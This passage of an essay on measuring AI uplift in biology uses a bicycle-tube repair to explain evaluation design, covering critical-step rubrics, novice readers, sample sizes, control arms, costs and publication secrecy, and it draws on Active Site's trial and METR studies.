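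Rodriguez and colleagues examined a decision that was easy to check in the notebooks and that they expected models to handle well. This makes the result more reliable for that decision, but a small lapse in sterile technique would be far harder to find. Nelly Mak, one of the researchers, also co-wrote SecureBio's reply on tacit knowledge. That is a good reason for someone with the opposite view to repeat the coding, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

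Checking the advice itself takes even more work. Among the unsolved problems in running such trials, METR lists going through hundreds of pages to notice where models gave wrong advice. A second model could help with the reading, though it may tend to make the same errors as the first.

The most important gap is that the recoding covers only people with models, although 14 of the 76 people without them (the control arm) also completed cloning. If the control arm chose the wrong materials about as often, the models helped no more than a search engine with this decision, and if it did so less often, the models led some people to choose worse. The two groups' similar rates of correct requests don't settle this, because they include people who asked for more than they needed. The control arm also kept notebooks, so researchers could make the comparison without recruiting more novices.

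## What the evidence asks of an uplift evaluation

Rodriguez and colleagues had to work out from notebooks which pieces of DNA participants had used, because the trial had recorded only which pieces they requested. An evaluator who decides in advance which choices and movements can ruin the result can record them as they happen. Mending a punctured bicycle tube is a convenient example for planning such an evaluation. It is safe, it takes a novice perhaps half an hour, and the evaluator can judge the repair by checking whether the tyre is still hard the next morning.

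### Scoring the critical steps

For each critical step, an evaluator can ask a question about the model's written answer and plan what to record when a novice follows it.

| Critical step | Question about the written answer | What to record in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hole | Does it explain how to find a hole too small to see? | Whether the person marks the right spot |
| Take the thorn out of the tyre | Does it tell the reader to feel around the inside? | Whether the thorn is out before the tube goes back |
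| Let the glue dry before adding the patch | Does it describe how the glue looks when it is ready? | How many minutes the person waits |
| Refit the tyre without pinching the tube | Does it give a way to check before inflating? | Whether the tube is free all the way round |

Averaging the scores for these steps would hide an error in one step that makes the whole repair fail. Suppose a scorer estimates a novice's chance of getting each step right. One answer gets 75% on each of the four steps. Another gets 100% on three but 0% on the fourth, because it tells the reader to press the patch onto wet glue. Both average 75%, but if the steps are independent, 32% of novices would mend the tube with the first answer and none would with the second.

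The drawback is that someone has to identify the critical steps beforehand, and people often disagree about where a procedure fails, as they did in *How2Everything*. A simple precaution is to have two or three people list the critical steps separately and keep every step that any of them names, since an unnecessary entry only adds a line to the form.

### Novice readers

Experts tend to overlook missing steps, so an evaluator needs novice readers as well as a bicycle mechanic. A novice can read each line next to a real wheel, point to the part it refers to, and say what they would do and what they expect to see afterwards.

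A few readers are enough to find the worst gaps. If a gap would trip up 30% of novices, there is an 83% chance that it will trip up at least one of five readers. For a gap that would trip up 10%, the chance is only 41%.

Each person can judge only one answer per task, because after that they are no longer a complete novice. Reading instructions is also easier than following them, as with the medicine labels, so novice readers can show that a text will fail but not that it will succeed.

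### Recording every step

When participants fail early in a trial, evaluators don't learn how they would have done on the later steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos study, recommends dividing a task into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the one before. For example, someone who never finds the hole in the tube would get a second tube with the hole marked and continue.

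In Active Site's trial, participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and they chose which tasks to work on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* therefore warns that the results for individual tasks mix the effect of the models with the effects of timing and of which participants reached each task. The trial's planned milestones for partial success came so late in each task that they barely separated people who had made good progress from those who had made none.

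Fresh tubes cost money, and nobody supplies sound replacements in real life. An evaluator should therefore record two results for each person, one for the original tube and one for the segments. Only the original-tube results measure how many people can do the whole job.

The people who assess the results shouldn't know which participants had a model, because pass marks sometimes have to change. Active Site lowered its pass mark for virus production after the trial because the supplies it had given participants made the original mark unrealistic. The researchers still didn't know which group had made which samples, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured one group.

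### Logging questions and actions

An evaluator needs both a chat log and a record of the work to tell bad advice from good advice that someone ignored. Notebooks miss many slips, so it helps to film the bench or have people scan a code on each item they pick up. The control arm needs the same records.

The Los Alamos team suggests having several observers independently record what people do rather than what they seem to be thinking. Observers should also note every time they help. Watching people this closely is expensive and intrusive, and it may make them more careful than they would be alone.

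The log should identify the exact model as well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, one of whom had noticed more and more refusals from what was supposedly the same model. In Active Site's trial, participants got two new models in the last weeks, so the result describes a changing set of models. Keeping one version throughout makes the comparison cleaner, but the result is then about an older model by the time anyone reads it.

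### Does a high score predict a mended tube?

Evaluators have compared the scores of written answers with expert judgments and, in Britain, with some laboratory runs. The published accounts don't show whether novices succeed more often with higher-scoring answers. Evaluators could test this fairly cheaply by using harmless tasks.

An evaluator could take eight tasks, such as mending a tube, baking a loaf and putting up a shelf, and collect five model-written answers to each. Some of the answers should be bad, because a test with only good answers can't show whether low scores predict failure. Experts and judging models would score all 40 answers before anyone tried them. The evaluator would then randomly assign 600 novices, 15 to each answer, and count how many succeeded.

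The comparison has to be between answers to the same task. A rubric might score answers about shelves higher than answers about bread only because shelves are easier. It would then seem to predict success across the whole set but be useless for choosing between two bread recipes.

Even with fifteen novices per answer, measured success rates are noisy. Suppose the true success rates of the answers average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even a perfect rubric would then have a correlation of only about 0.86 with the measured rates, or about 0.70 with five novices per answer. The number of answers also matters, since with 40, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

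A rubric should also predict success better than simpler measures, such as the length of the answer, since judging models tend to favour longer answers. The same data would show whether adding a second mark for what a novice can use, like the one for the nut recipe, predicts success better than correctness alone. If it doesn't, evaluators can drop the second mark.

It would also be worthwhile to have a few bicycle mechanics follow the low-scoring answers, to see how many of a text's faults a skilled person can make up for.

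If each attempt costs $50 in pay and materials, the exercise costs $30,000, less than 2% of the cost of Active Site's trial. The main doubt is whether the results would carry over to laboratory work. The most relevant tasks are those with hidden or delayed failures, such as baking bread, where the dough may not rise because the baker killed the yeast with hot water an hour earlier. A rubric that works on bread would still need testing on harmless laboratory tasks, but one that fails is unlikely to do better in a laboratory.

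### Testing cues, pictures and detail together

The experiments on wording usually changed one or two features at a time. A factorial trial changes several at once by using every combination. For example, instructions for mending a tube could include or omit success cues, include or omit pictures, and give brief or full detail, which makes eight versions.

This is efficient because every participant contributes to all three comparisons. To detect a rise in success from 40% to 55% for any one feature, the trial needs about 340 people in total, or 43 for each version. Three separate trials would need about 1,030. But the trial would be much weaker at showing whether the features work better together. To detect whether adding pictures changes the effect of cues by 15 percentage points, it would need about four times as many people, or nearly 1,400.

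The versions need careful writing. If the full version adds cues as well as detail, the trial can't separate their effects. If the brief version is in odd English, like some of the text in Schorr and Glock's toy-cart experiment, readers may fail because of the wording rather than the missing detail. The evaluator should also count the errors people make and how many they catch, because theory predicts that cues mainly help people catch errors.

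All the earlier experiments started from correct instructions, so a version with a planted mistake would be a useful addition. It could tell people to let the glue dry for ten seconds, then add the cue that the glue should look dull before the patch goes on. At ten seconds the glue would still be shiny. If more people wait long enough with the cue than without it, cues can protect novices from some of a model's errors as well as their own.

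### A fixed answer or a conversation

Giving participants a fixed text makes it easy to see which feature of the instructions helped, but people usually get instructions by talking to a chatbot. Combining the two in one trial is hard, because a participant whose text leaves out cues, such as how to tell when glue is ready, can ask the chatbot for them.

A separate trial could give everyone the same first answer and let only half ask follow-up questions. The difference between the two groups' results would show how much the conversation helps, or how much it hurts if the model gives bad advice later on. A third group could receive another participant's questions and answers in writing. If this group did as well as the people who had asked questions, the extra information would explain the benefit. If it did worse, that would suggest that people need answers about their own experiment.

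### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can do a difficult task without a model and 10% can do it with one. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives 80% power. Here *n* = 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or roughly 430 people per group. Other pairs of rates give very different numbers.

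| Success without a model | Success with a model | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 40% | 50% | about 385 |

Active Site's groups of 76 and 77 were about the size needed to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, which is close to what the researchers had expected. The 16 studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had a median total of 110 participants, so most could detect only large effects.

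The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, so that there is room for improvement. The table supports this if models help a lot of people, since a rise from 5% to 15% takes far fewer participants to detect than a rise from 40% to 50%. But if a model only doubles a very low rate, a hard task is a poor choice. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running a larger pilot without models, or by checking the overall success rate partway through and recruiting more people if it is low. Checking the overall rate doesn't require anyone to know which group is ahead.

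Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence must be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows only a 0.5% chance of a false positive for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample from 430 to about 730. The Los Alamos team thinks people and settings vary too much for significance tests to be meaningful, and prefers a detailed description of what people did. Its rule of thumb for the size of the group with a model is 1 divided by the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group should have about 100 people.

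That rule overstates what small trials can show. If 1% of people can succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one success, and it takes about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%. A single success also doesn't show that the person needed the model. Descriptive studies are a good way to learn how models help or mislead people, but finding out whether more people succeed still requires counting successes in two groups, one with the model and one without.

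### What early success can't prove

Measuring intermediate results allows smaller trials because more people achieve them. For example, if a model raised the share of people who find the hole in the tube from 60% to 85% (invented figures), a trial could detect that with fewer than 50 people per group. Active Site similarly used its step-by-step records to estimate an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that models helped people get further, even though the final success rates were largely inconclusive.

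But a model can help more people find the hole without helping more of them mend the tube. Suppose 60% of people find the hole without the model and 85% find it with the model. Without the model, 50% then wait long enough for the glue and 80% refit the tyre properly, so the success rate is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 24%. If the model also gives bad advice about the glue, so that only 35% wait long enough, the success rate with the model is 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.80, which is also about 24%.

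An evaluator can use intermediate results to see where a model helps and decide which step to study next. To predict final success from them, the evaluator also needs to know that the later steps don't cancel the gain.

### Whom to compare with

Evaluators have usually compared people who have a model with people who have only the internet, but that comparison is getting harder to make. In an experiment that started in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

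The developers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Its first study, in early 2025, had found a 19% slowdown from AI. The new data showed a speed-up of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these new figures unreliable and probably too low.

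A control arm of people who depend on AI would bias the result in the opposite direction, making a model look more useful than it is. The post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who have come to depend on AI are slower without it than engineers used to be, and gives the example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without AI.

Both problems are probably smaller for novices in a laboratory, who have no laboratory skills to lose. In Active Site's trial, 12 of the 76 people in the control arm and 13 of the 77 people given models dropped out or missed too many sessions, so being refused a model doesn't seem to have driven people away. Four people in the control arm admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusions.

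Keeping AI out still takes effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use chatbots after hours. Active Site supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest letting participants admit to cheating afterwards without penalty, so that researchers can exclude their data.

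One alternative is to give everyone a model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, and participants couldn't avoid a task by not submitting it. The researchers also measured progress on a scale, so partial progress still provided useful data.

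Comparing two models shows how much more one helps than the other, but not how much either helps compared with having no model, so the right comparison depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

| Question | Comparison group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What do models add to the internet? | People with the internet but no AI | People may refuse, cheat or be out of practice |
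| What does a new model add to the last one? | People with the last model | Says nothing about the total effect |
| What does it add to what anyone can download? | People with a fixed, freely available model | The fixed model goes out of date |

Comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a large cumulative change. If each of five releases enabled another 4% of novices to succeed, a trial with 430 people per group might well miss every rise, although together they would add 20 percentage points. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Including the same old model in every trial would show the total increase, but each trial would need another group.

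The chance to measure a group without AI can pass, as it has with developers. According to *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, anyone is unlikely ever to repeat METR's original measurements. Evaluators who want to know how novices do without AI should probably collect that data soon, on a wide range of harmless tasks.

### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR published reflections on the trial by one of its researchers, who compares this cost with about $0.4 million for one well-known set of virology questions and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a larger biology test. Test questions can be reused, but models often master them within months. The researcher thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

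At Active Site's average cost per person, two groups of 430 would cost about $10.7 million, which is probably an overestimate, since the author says most costs are fixed. The author also says that adding another model is straightforward, which is true if participants can choose freely among the models, as they could in this trial. Comparing two models requires a separate group for each, though the groups could share a control arm.

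Since companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, the author proposes running trials about every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial found a problem, the company would strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only if the company can still restrict the model after release. A model that people have downloaded can't be recalled, so the evidence has to be gathered before release.

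Researchers are far from that pace, since they have not yet run laboratory trials with 2026 models. Software tasks need no laboratory, and *we need to get serious about uplift studies* argues that experiments with people using AI can be cheap and meaningful. A sensible budget might therefore pay for frequent small studies of software and harmless household tasks, and an occasional large laboratory study.

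### Two ways to read a null result

METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after Active Site's trial found no significant difference. Nobody should dismiss that evidence merely because it was unwelcome or because newer models exist. In 2025, the models in the trial did not enable most novices to finish the work.

A null result can also be read as a lower bound that better models and more practised users will exceed. There are good reasons to expect more uplift than in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thinks a complete beginner may gain little from AI at first but succeed with it after six months of learning to use it. The Active Site researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

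"Lower bound" is a little too strong, though, because the trial didn't rule out that models make people slightly less successful, and its participants worked in unusually favourable conditions. The result gives weak reassurance about the models and users of mid-2025 and very little about later ones, and it covers only one route to harm.

Evaluators can make a null result more informative by deciding beforehand how much uplift would matter. If the threshold is five more successes per hundred people, and the true success rate is 5% with or without a model, a trial needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise that large. Ruling out a five-point rise is much more useful than finding no significant difference, because a trial with ten people would usually find no significant difference too.

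Another way is to add a group that gets expert help with using the model but not with the task. If these people also fail, it becomes harder to argue that ordinary novices will succeed once they learn to write better prompts. If they do much better than the others, the result without that help was probably too low. The conclusion should name the model and the kind of user, and evaluators should revisit it when either changes.

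### When the rubric is itself a guide

A good rubric for a dangerous task would list the steps that matter most, how to tell whether each has worked, and what to do if it hasn't. That is close to the instructions a novice needs. Scoring critical steps and cues separately makes a rubric more useful both to an evaluator and to someone who wants to cause harm.

This is a strong argument for developing the methods on harmless tasks. Evaluators can publish everything from a test on repairing punctured tubes, including the rubric, the answers, the scores and a film of every failure. Others can then find mistakes in the method before anyone applies it to a secret task.

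Trials can use harmless laboratory tasks in place of dangerous ones. The Los Alamos team puts safety first among its criteria for choosing these tasks, and requires each task to stay safe even if a novice makes mistakes, such as mixing materials that the instructions keep apart. Active Site used harmless materials and had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing the results.

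A stand-in task may leave out what makes the dangerous task hard. A few people with the right clearance could compare the two tasks and publish only their judgment of how well they match. Readers would have to trust that judgment, but this is better than assuming the tasks match well.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Three of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews will probably never be published, and one interviewee complained that companies' reports often don't even say whether people had a day or a week for the task. Evaluators can publish the time allowed, the number of participants, their experience, the success rate in each group, how well the scorers agreed, and how often high-scoring and low-scoring answers worked. None of these details would help an attacker, and evaluators can still withhold the steps, materials and rubric items.

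Withholding the items also stops developers from training models to satisfy them. But errors in a secret rubric are harder to find, so at least one independent reviewer should be able to see the whole rubric and repeat the scoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a study that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of published articles, in fields where researchers had to share their data and code.
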